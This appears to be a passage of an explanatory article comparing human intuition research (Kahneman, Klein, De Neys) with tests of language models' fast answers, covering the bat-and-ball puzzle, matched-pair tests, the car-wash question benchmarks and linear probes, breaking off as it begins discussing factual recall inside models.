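# Can a Language Model Tell Its Skilled Fast Answers from Substituted Ones?

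## Two kinds of fast answer and why people confuse them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can write out reasoning before answering a question, or it can give a fast answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it.

Some fast answers are skilled, meaning that they rest on regularities the model learned in training for the question asked. Others come from substitution, in which the model answers an easier, related question without saying so. Both kinds read equally fluently, so someone who asks about a drug interaction or a filing deadline cannot tell whether to trust the answer, and often has no quick way to check it. If the model could tell skilled answers from substituted ones, it could flag the doubtful ones or work through the problem instead.

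No published experiment seems to have asked a model to sort its own fast answers into skilled and substituted ones. Researchers have separately tested how an answer comes about, what traces the process leaves inside the model, and what the model can report about it. The distinction comes from the psychology of human judgment, where two research traditions had long studied opposite halves of it. Gary Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies professionals at work and tends to admire them. Daniel Kahneman's, heuristics and biases, runs experiments in which intuitive judgment goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most of what mattered.

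### Skill as recognition

The study of skilled intuition began with chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly spot the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't consider at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later attributed the difference to memory for patterns, and estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 of them. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the experiment behind this view. After a brief look at a position from a real game, a master recalls it more accurately than a novice, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. The master has learned the regularities of real games, and this knowledge helps only where those regularities hold.

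Simon drew a general definition of intuition from this work. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote, and Kahneman and Klein both endorse the definition. By this definition, a child who recognizes a dog is doing the same kind of thing as the grandmaster.

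Klein and two colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies used recognition to decide what to do. The commanders usually came up with only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare them when time was short. They imagined carrying out that option to see whether it would work in the building in front of them, changed it if it had a flaw, and turned to the next most plausible option only if they could not easily fix the first. The first option came from patterns they had learned over more than ten years of real and imagined fires.

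Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and based a training programme on the cues. The nurses had been relying on real signs of infection without knowing what those signs were.

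If intuition is recognition, developing it requires two conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. The environment must be valid, meaning that its cues predict outcomes reliably enough for someone to learn them. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A building about to collapse in a fire very likely gives early signs, so an experienced commander's hunch about it deserves some trust. A trader's hunch about a share price deserves little, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

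An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player finds bets that pay in the long run even though any one of them can lose. In other environments, people learn false lessons. The standard example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

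Professionals are also often skilled at only some parts of their job. An auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It contributes to misplaced confidence, because both professionals and observers have trouble telling where the skill stops.

### Substitution

An answer may come to mind even when a person lacks the relevant skill. Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), proposed that many such answers come from one process, which they called attribute substitution. A person who has to judge one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead judges a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). Asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year, people may in effect report how easily they can think of examples.

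Kahneman and Frederick attach three conditions to the process:

- The target attribute is hard to get at. Nobody substitutes when the question is their own date of birth, because memory supplies the answer directly.
- A related attribute is easy to get at, either because perception delivers it automatically or because something has just brought it to mind.
- The slower, reflective part of thinking fails to detect the swap and correct it.

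Kahneman and Amos Tversky had tested the idea in 1973 with a character sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who is orderly, writes dull prose and has little sympathy for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, and had told the second group that it came from personality tests of doubtful worth. A sensible ranking by probability would have followed the size of the fields, roughly the reverse of the ranking by resemblance, but the two groups' average rankings had a correlation of .97.

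A simpler case is Julie, a university student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as reading at four. They have judged how precocious Julie was and converted that judgment into a grade.

Some assumed figures make the error visible. Suppose that grades at Julie's university average 3.0 on a four-point scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.4. Suppose that reading at four puts her two standard deviations above other children, and that the correlation between early reading and later grades is 0.3, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best estimate is then:

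average + correlation × (her standing in reading) × (standard deviation of grades)
= 3.0 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.4
= 3.24

The intuitive answer puts Julie as far above average in grades as she was in reading, which gives 3.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8. That would be correct only if the correlation were 1. Statisticians call the lower estimate regressive because the weaker the evidence, the closer it is to the average.

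Julie may still finish with a 3.8. If grades spread around the estimate in a bell curve, about one in fourteen students with her history would do that well or better. A substituted answer can therefore be right, just as a good poker player's bet can lose. Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from its provenance, the process that produced it.

The best-known example of substitution is a problem about prices. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 between them, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents springs to mind. Write *b* for the price of the ball in dollars, so that the bat costs *b* + 1.00:

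*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*b* = 0.10
*b* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. On the usual account, people treat "the bat costs a dollar *more than the ball*" as "the bat costs a dollar." They then solve *b* + 1.00 = 1.10 for the price of the ball and correctly get 10 cents. Shane Frederick found that about half of students at universities such as MIT and Princeton got the problem wrong, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Some language models have made the same mistake.

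Not everyone accepts that the 10-cent answer is a case of one attribute standing in for another. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a paper that infers mental processes from the pattern of people's errors, classes it as the exact execution of the wrong calculation. It argues that people who went by a vague impression would not nearly all produce the same number. Either way, people answered an easier question than the one they were asked, so the case still counts as substitution in the broad sense. But a wrong calculation and a loose impression are different processes, so we should not expect them to leave the same traces.

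According to Kahneman and Klein, people who have a skilled response to a task will use it, and error-producing mechanisms such as substitution operate only when they have none. A forum post, *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, gives a first-person example. Its writer has practised ratios and exponential growth enough that the right answers to two similar trick questions come to mind immediately, and the tempting wrong ones feel bad. On the bat and ball problem, the writer still has to stare for a minute while the wrong answer, 10 cents, interferes.

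### Why the two feel alike

Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no way to know where their intuitions came from. They write that there is "no subjective marker" to separate correct intuitions from those that a poor heuristic produced. In both cases a single response comes to mind, and the person is unaware of the cues behind it.

Confidence does not reliably separate the two kinds of answer, because it often depends much more on whether people's information is consistent than on whether it is any good. Julie's case is extreme because there is only one fact, so there is nothing for it to contradict. Flimsy, redundant evidence has a similar effect, as when five people repeat one rumour and seem to confirm each other. Larger bodies of data show the resulting overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70%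 of the time.

Kahneman had encountered the problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After the tests and the interview, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how that person would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

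Klein's experience suggests that some experts do recognize the limits of their skill, and the article acknowledges this. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and good physicians notice when a case fits no familiar category. Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with their general claim by distinguishing two abilities. An expert who senses an anomaly has noticed something odd about the patient or the weather. Telling from one's own mental state where a judgment came from is a different ability, and Kahneman and Klein see little evidence that even experts have it.

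Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had made a broader case against such self-knowledge in 1977, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the cause of a choice often do not observe it, and instead give a plausible cause for that kind of choice, much as an onlooker would. An accurate report about one's own thinking is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge if an onlooker could have guessed it.

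Expertise doesn't make people better at explaining how they reach their answers. Practice turns steps that once took conscious effort into habits, and experts stop noticing them. Larrick and Feiler note that researchers who try to build expert judgment into AI systems cannot rely on experts' own accounts, which are often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to disregard the feeling of confidence and look at the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it. An outsider can also apply this test to a model and its training.

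### Evidence that people sense something

Wim De Neys and his colleagues have challenged the idea that people who substitute notice nothing. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) gave 248 undergraduates two problems each, in varying order. One was the bat-and-ball problem with different objects. The other was a control without the words "more than": a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and the question is the price of the banana. After each answer, the students rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100%.

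The control problem explicitly asks the easy question that people supposedly substitute for the harder one. The two problems are therefore nearly identical, but the answer to the easy question is correct only for the control. Students who were completely unaware of the substitution would in effect be doing the same subtraction twice, and should feel equally sure both times.

Of the students, 98% answered the control problem correctly and 21% answered the standard problem correctly. Among those who got the standard problem wrong, 99.5% gave the answer that substitution predicts. These students were less confident in their wrong answer than in their answer to the control (p < .0001). The version of the problem accounted for 23% of the variation in confidence that remained after removing stable differences between people (partial eta squared = .23).

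Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues (2013) answer two objections in *Development of Substitution Bias Sensitivity*. The first is that people are naturally less sure about a harder question. But the standard problem is harder only for someone who has noticed the extra words, and the experiment set out to detect whether people notice them. The second is that the students were guessing and knew it. Guesses would have varied, but almost all the wrong answers were the same number.

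Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020), in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the study with 264 students at McGill University, as part of a replication programme for students. Half of the participants solved the standard problem, far more than in the original study, perhaps because some had met it before. Among the 44% who substituted, confidence was again lower than on the control problem (F(1, 114) = 31.62), while those who solved the problem showed hardly any difference. That F value corresponds to a partial eta squared of about .22, very close to the original. It also implies that the average drop in confidence was about half the standard deviation of the individual drops. If those drops followed a bell curve, roughly seven in ten substituters felt less sure of the wrong answer, and the rest felt as sure or surer.

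Age seems to matter. In 115 French pupils of about fifteen, Rossi and colleagues found a smaller drop than in the adults of the original study, which would fit the late development of error monitoring in the brain. The difference between the age groups just missed the usual threshold for significance, so it is only suggestive.

Other tasks and measures support the original result. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, used problems in which a personal description suggests one answer and the proportions of the groups suggest another. Participants solved only 20% of these, compared with 95% of control problems in which both suggested the same answer, and their confidence was about 10% lower than on the controls. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) replaced the single rating with a questionnaire and found a feeling of error in people who had got the bat-and-ball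 problem wrong. Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Second-guess*, let people answer a second time. Those who had first said 10 cents mostly went lower. They did not know that the answer was 5 cents, but they had some sense that their first answer was too high.

So people who substitute have some sense that they are doing it, but their confidence does not reliably tell them where an answer came from. The experiment compares a person's confidence on one problem with the same person's confidence on a control, and people answering questions in ordinary life have no control for comparison. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that people were about as confident in their wrong answers on the test, which consists of problems like the bat and ball, as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. They were even more confident in their right answers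 on the test, so confidence carried some information within one kind of problem. But a person who took a certain level of confidence as the sign of a sound answer, whatever the subject, would accept the substituted answers too.

It is also unclear what causes the doubt. The standard problem contains the words "more than", which the substituted answer ignores, and people who half-notice them could become less confident without any access to the process that produced "10 cents". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *you may already be aware of your cognitive biases*, suggested that people may be quite unaware of the swap until someone asks how sure they are, and that the question itself may prompt them to reflect. Ratings collected after the answer cannot rule that out.

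The doubt doesn't help people much either. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, that tried various ways of getting people to reflect. Participants often kept their wrong intuition after reflecting, and many stood by it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

### How a language model produces an answer

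Psychologists studying people have to work from ratings, second guesses and interviews, but researchers with access to a language model's internal workings can record every number in the computation that leads to an answer. Readers need only a few technical ideas to follow what researchers do with those numbers.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program picks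 a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

Suppose the text so far is the bat-and-ball question and the start of a reply, and the token "10" has a score of 4, the token "5" has a score of 3, and all other scores are too low to matter. The probability of "10" is then *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*³), or about 73%, and the probability of "5" is about 27%. These probabilities don't show where an answer came from, since a well-learned fact and an often-repeated association could both produce 73%.

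A model giving a fast answer has only one pass through its layers to get from the question to the first token of the answer. When it writes out its reasoning, each step becomes part of the text, and the model can use it in the next step.

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and word position. In large models it contains thousands of numbers, which may mean nothing individually to a human reader. To check whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information, researchers often use a simple classifier called a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a yes. To build a probe that detects correct answers, a researcher records the hidden states behind, say, a thousand answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and uses a fitting procedure to find the weights that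 best separate the two groups. The researcher then tests whether the same weights work on answers that weren't used in the fitting.

A probe that passes shows that the information is present in a form simple enough to extract. The model may still not use that information, and may be unable to state it. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If all the substituted answers in the sample were about prices and all the skilled ones about geography, the probe could score perfectly by detecting prices.

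The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"; some papers write AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1.0 is perfect. Take a probe for substitution and five answers whose provenance is known:

| Answer | Provenance | Probe's score |
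|---|---|---|
| A | substituted | 0.9 |
| B | skilled | 0.6 |
| C | substituted | 0.4 |
| D | skilled | 0.3 |
| E | skilled | 0.1 |

Two substituted and three skilled answers make six possible pairs. Answer A outscores all three skilled answers. Answer C outscores D and E but not B. The probe thus ranks five pairs of the six correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

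The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of substitution. It also depends heavily on which cases are compared. Suppose the score is people's doubt about an answer, and the positive cases are wrong answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test. Mata's results imply an AUROC above 0.5 when the negative cases are right answers to the same test. The AUROC would probably be close to 0.5 if the negative cases were instead right answers to general-knowledge questions, where confidence was about the same.

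## How to recognise substitution in a model's answers

The table in the AUROC example listed where each answer came from. With a real model, researchers have to find that out, and the answers themselves are the easiest evidence to collect. These answers are evidence only about the first link, how an answer comes about.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence of substitution. Suppose a model says that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents. It may have substituted an easier subtraction for the problem. But "10 cents" also appears in articles about the puzzle, and the model may have recited it. A salient cue (a detail that stands out in the text) may have biased the answer without the model answering a different question. Or the model may have misread the problem and missed the words "more than". A right answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may have recited the solution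 from the same articles.

### The matched-pair test

Researchers can separate most of these explanations with a matched pair of nearly identical problems. The easy question and the real one have the same answer in one problem but different answers in the other. De Neys and his colleagues gave their students such a pair. Tests of language models also need a version with changed numbers, because the models may have memorized the famous version.

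For the bat and ball, the control says that the bat costs $1, without "more than the ball". The version with changed numbers keeps the original wording but raises the total to $1.40. The ball then costs 20 cents and the bat $1.20. Each way of answering leaves a different pattern:

| What the model does | Original, total $1.10 | Control, total $1.10 | Changed numbers, total $1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
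| Answers the question asked | 5 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Subtracts $1 from the total (substitution) | 10 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Recites the famous wrong answer | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Recites the famous right answer | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Recites the famous method (subtract $1, then halve) | 5 cents | 5 cents | 20 cents |

A correct answer to the original problem doesn't show whether a model understands it or is reciting the answer or the method. A model that recites the method will fail the control, where the bat simply costs $1 and halving gives the wrong answer. A model that substitutes will get the control right, but its wrong answer to the original problem will change to 40 cents in the version with new numbers.

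Misreading is harder to rule out. A model that misses the words "more than" gives the same three answers as one that substitutes, and on the usual account of the human error the two are nearly the same. A model may also mistake the control question for a misprint of the famous bat-and-ball puzzle, "correct" it, and answer 5 cents. Testers can check for that by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. They also need many versions of the question and repeated runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

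### Reflection tests during and after training

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 on three puzzles, each in 50 new versions with changed numbers and settings. The first was the bat and ball puzzle. In the second, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the model has to work out how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets (the tempting answer is 4 hours, but the right one is 7). In the third, something doubles every day. For example, a colony of bats fills a cave on day 60, and the model has to work out when the cave was half full (the tempting answer is day 30, but the right one is day 59).

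The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting; GPT-1 replied "a lot" to one puzzle. Tempting answers made up less than 5% of the replies from these models, 21% from the larger GPT-3-curie, and 70 to 90% from the largest GPT-3 models. Among 455 people, the figure was 55%. The increase with model size makes sense if the errors come from substitution, since a model has to understand a puzzle fairly well before it can find the easier question inside it. Two of the smaller models got 15% of the puzzles right, but almost all of these were tailoring puzzles, where copying the most frequent number in the text gives the right answer.

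The error nearly disappeared in the ChatGPT models. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer 15% of the time and the correct one 59% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 never gave the tempting answer and was correct 96% of the time. Both usually wrote out their reasoning first. When the researchers told them not to, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 gave the tempting answer 10% of the time, but 88% of its fast answers were still correct, compared with 95% before.

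Hagendorff and colleagues call this a well-developed intuition, and they produced something similar in an older model by giving it worked examples before each question. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the tailoring puzzles with two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles with seven, and from 0% to about 78% on the price puzzles with thirty. But the study had no controls like those in the table. All of its price puzzles can be solved by subtracting and then halving, so a model that had learned only that recipe would have scored just as well.

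More recently, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the error through training in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They studied OLMo3, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. They made 200 variants of each reflection problem and compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and the tempting one. The model didn't write out any reasoning, so these were all fast answers.

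The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, mostly kept giving the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball and doubling problems. The larger one, with 32 billion, alternated between right and tempting answers during training. Such switches can be abrupt. In a related test, the model saw a few solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, and then had to work out 68 − 60, where continuing the pattern gives 4. The larger model scored 81% at one checkpoint, 0% after another 20 billion tokens of training, and nearly 82% after 20 billion more.

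The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady while it switched between deeper and shallower ways of answering, and a single extra training step barely changed its answers, so random jitter is a poor explanation for the switches. Wen and colleagues suspect that the two ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one it uses. Switches on different sets of questions usually happened at different times. This looks like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe in professionals, except that the boundaries of a model's skill can move from one week of training to the next.

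### Familiar problems with one changed phrase

Unlike the bat-and-ball error, recitation makes a model do well on the familiar version of a problem and badly on the unfamiliar one, even if the unfamiliar one is easier. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this pattern with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one familiar problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

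Models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the familiar ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23% and OpenAI's o1 from 86% to 30%, though both write long reasoning before they answer. Extra reasoning doesn't help if it is all about the familiar problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on the altered problems with long reasoning and 27% without it.

The annotators who wrote the pairs could not change only the numbers, because models handle new numbers well. The models therefore seem to recite a method, as in the last row of the table. This is still substitution in the broad sense, though the replacement is easier only because it appeared so often in training.

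Yan and colleagues also checked whether the models were silently correcting what looked like misprints, by telling them that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, and some models read so literally that they did worse on the familiar problems. However, a fifth of the altered problems have no solution, and a model may fail those simply because it habitually supplies an answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

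A large gap between a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar words can be misleading evidence of memorization. In a small experiment reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to count letters with its reasoning switched off. It counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 95 times out of 100, but never correctly counted the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy". With reasoning on, it was always right about both. Memorizing the answer for "raspberry" can't fully explain the gap, because without reasoning the model also counted the s's in "laspbelly" correctly 99 times and the b's in "baspbebbby" 90 times, and it cannot have memorized those answers. Something about "waspbewwy" in particular must have caused part of the trouble.

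In the same experiment, with reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 still spelled out the word letter by letter in every visible reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 87% of its replies. Both scored 100%, but most of those answers were not fast. Testers who want to study fast answers need to check what the model wrote, because switching reasoning off does not guarantee a fast answer.

### The car-wash question

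In the best-known recent case, from February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car", said the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. They seem to have answered a different question, how best to travel 50 metres, for which walking is good advice.

For the software company Opper, Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times:

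| Correct answers out of 10 | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | five models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1 or 2 | seven models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

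A polling firm put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. The models that said walk mostly reasoned that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich calls this "correct reasoning about the wrong problem", which is a fair description of substitution. Some models that gave the right answer reasoned no better. Two models from Perplexity said to drive because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so driving pollutes less. In later runs, one of them made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

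*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested which prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car wash question correctly, with the distance set at 100 metres and 20 attempts for each prompt. The model failed every time when given only the question. It succeeded 6 times when told what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway. It succeeded 17 times when given no new facts but told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. In all 17 successes it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person.

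The model had the relevant knowledge. When it failed on the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. That follow-up was a heavy hint, but the model could use it only because it could work out the rest.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short instructions and got 100 correct answers out of 100. When Jo put the same four steps into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. One reply from a separate trial supports this. It opened with a fast answer, "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be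 there, and ended with a reasoned recommendation to drive, which contradicted the opening.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model with a perfect score on the car-wash question may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it has come to favour driving whatever the errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these two explanations by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, for which the person should walk.

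They extended the idea to CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices in two versions that differ by a word or two. In one, changing a couch to a lamp removes the reason to drive. Human raters confirmed that each edit reverses the sensible choice. The score, which Li and colleagues call selectivity, is a subtraction:

selectivity = (share of cautious choices when the requirement holds) − (share when it does not)

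The cautious choice is the one the requirement would call for, such as driving. Selectivity is the rate at which a model makes that choice when it is needed, minus the rate when it is not. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, however well it does on the famous question. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it was not, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The raters scored 0.87, which is inflated because their own ratings decided which items stayed in the set. Of the ten models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, at 0.88.

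Jo never tried the gift-card version, so the 100 correct answers don't show whether the short prompt made the model think about the car or only made it more likely to say "drive". In most of Jo's successes, the model did mention that the car had to be there, which favours the first explanation. But similar prompts did poorly on the paired test. Asking models to break the goal into steps clearly improved selectivity in only one of four models, and by just 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first didn't change its performance when a requirement held, but made it 5 points more likely to apply a requirement that didn't.

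Pairs also help when a puzzle has become famous. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says that the puzzle no longer works on chatbots because "it's been learned". If so, a right answer to the original question is now weak evidence of anything. A model that has only learned to say "drive" near the words "car wash" should get the gift card question wrong, and it should still fail on less famous questions of the same type.

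Models tested in July 2026 still failed on those. The ten models made the cautious choice 73% of the time when the task required some object to be at the destination, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The models ran with their usual reasoning settings, so the errors are not confined to fast answers.

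The most recent models with published results on this kind of question are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave them and ten other models 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The requests included figures that invite a calculation. GPT-5.5 spotted the flaw and declined to go along with it 46% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 55% of the time. These scores are low by design, because the researchers kept only requests that had already fooled a strong model. They still show that the weakness persists in models newer than the ones in which it became well known.

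### Does "substitution" explain the error or rename it?

Any wrong answer is the right answer to some other question, so calling an error "substitution" does not by itself explain it. In the LessWrong post *Prereq*, Hazard (2019) asks how one could tell a mind that swaps the question and answers the new one from a mind that applies a rule of thumb to the original. Hazard's answer is that Kahneman seems to mean that people answer *as if* they had heard the other question, not that they literally swap one for the other.

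Read that way, substitution is a claim about the pattern of answers, and it is stricter than the rival claim that a salient cue misled the model. The cue account predicts only that a prominent detail will push the answer in one direction, whereas substitution predicts the specific wrong answer and that it will change whenever the answer to the easier question changes. The doubling puzzles support the substitution account. The tempting answer to the bat-cave puzzle is 30 days, which comes from the easy calculation "half of 60". The number 30 appears nowhere in the text, so GPT-3 could not have copied it from a prominent figure. The two accounts are harder to separate on the tailoring puzzles, because the tempting answer is already in the question.

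When a question has only two possible answers, as the car-wash question does, testers have to vary something else. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km and compared the trip to the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where only distance matters. They had seven models answer immediately and recorded the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive". A score of 2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive" (*e*^2.2 ≈ 9).

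If a model had replaced the car-wash question completely, its scores for the two trips should coincide at every distance. If it acted on the need to bring the car, "drive" should win at every distance and the score should hardly vary. The results fell in between. The scores for the two trips fell with distance in much the same way (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but those for the car wash were lower throughout. The models therefore switched to driving sooner, as these five show:

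| Model | Shortest distance tested at which it drives for coffee | Shortest distance tested at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B answers the car wash question correctly even at 10 metres, but only because it has little preference for walking in the first place. Its score still falls with distance, as the other models' scores do.

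These models answered mostly according to distance, but the purpose of the trip had some influence too. That influence resembles the lowered confidence that De Neys and his colleagues found in students who substituted, and it is open to the same objection. Words about washing a car may make "drive" more likely just because cars and driving occur together in text, even if the model doesn't understand why the car must come along. The coffee-shop questions can't rule that out, since they don't mention a car wash.

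Some evidence that seems to favour the cue account fits substitution equally well. In a larger set of questions from the same study, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the misleading cue got weaker. But in the car-wash example, weakening the cue means moving the car wash to ten minutes' walk or two miles away, and at two miles a model that considered only the distance could also sensibly answer "drive". Wu and colleagues found that models fell for impossible requests more often when the text contained more numbers. That seems to be an effect of salience, but a text full of numbers also looks more like a calculation exercise, which gives the model an easier question to answer.

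Their results conflict more with another part of the definition, the failure to notice. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the flaw in the request and then went along with it. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, then chose walking. Errors like these are not substitution in Kahneman and Frederick's sense, but a tester who counted only final answers could not tell them apart from it. Even a perfectly matched pair shows only how a model's answer depends on the wording. A model that first settles the distance question and then adjusts for the car could produce the same scores as one that weighs both at once.

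## What happens inside a model when a familiar association gives the wrong answer

Different processes can produce the same pattern of answers, so researchers have also traced the computation behind those answers. They have made the most progress on simple factual questions, where a model gives a fast answer by completing a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with a name. The experiments test the first two links, which are how an answer comes about and what traces the process leaves in the model's hidden states.

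### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced recall in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 incomplete sentences with a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and used only sentences that the model completed correctly, in this case with "Apple".

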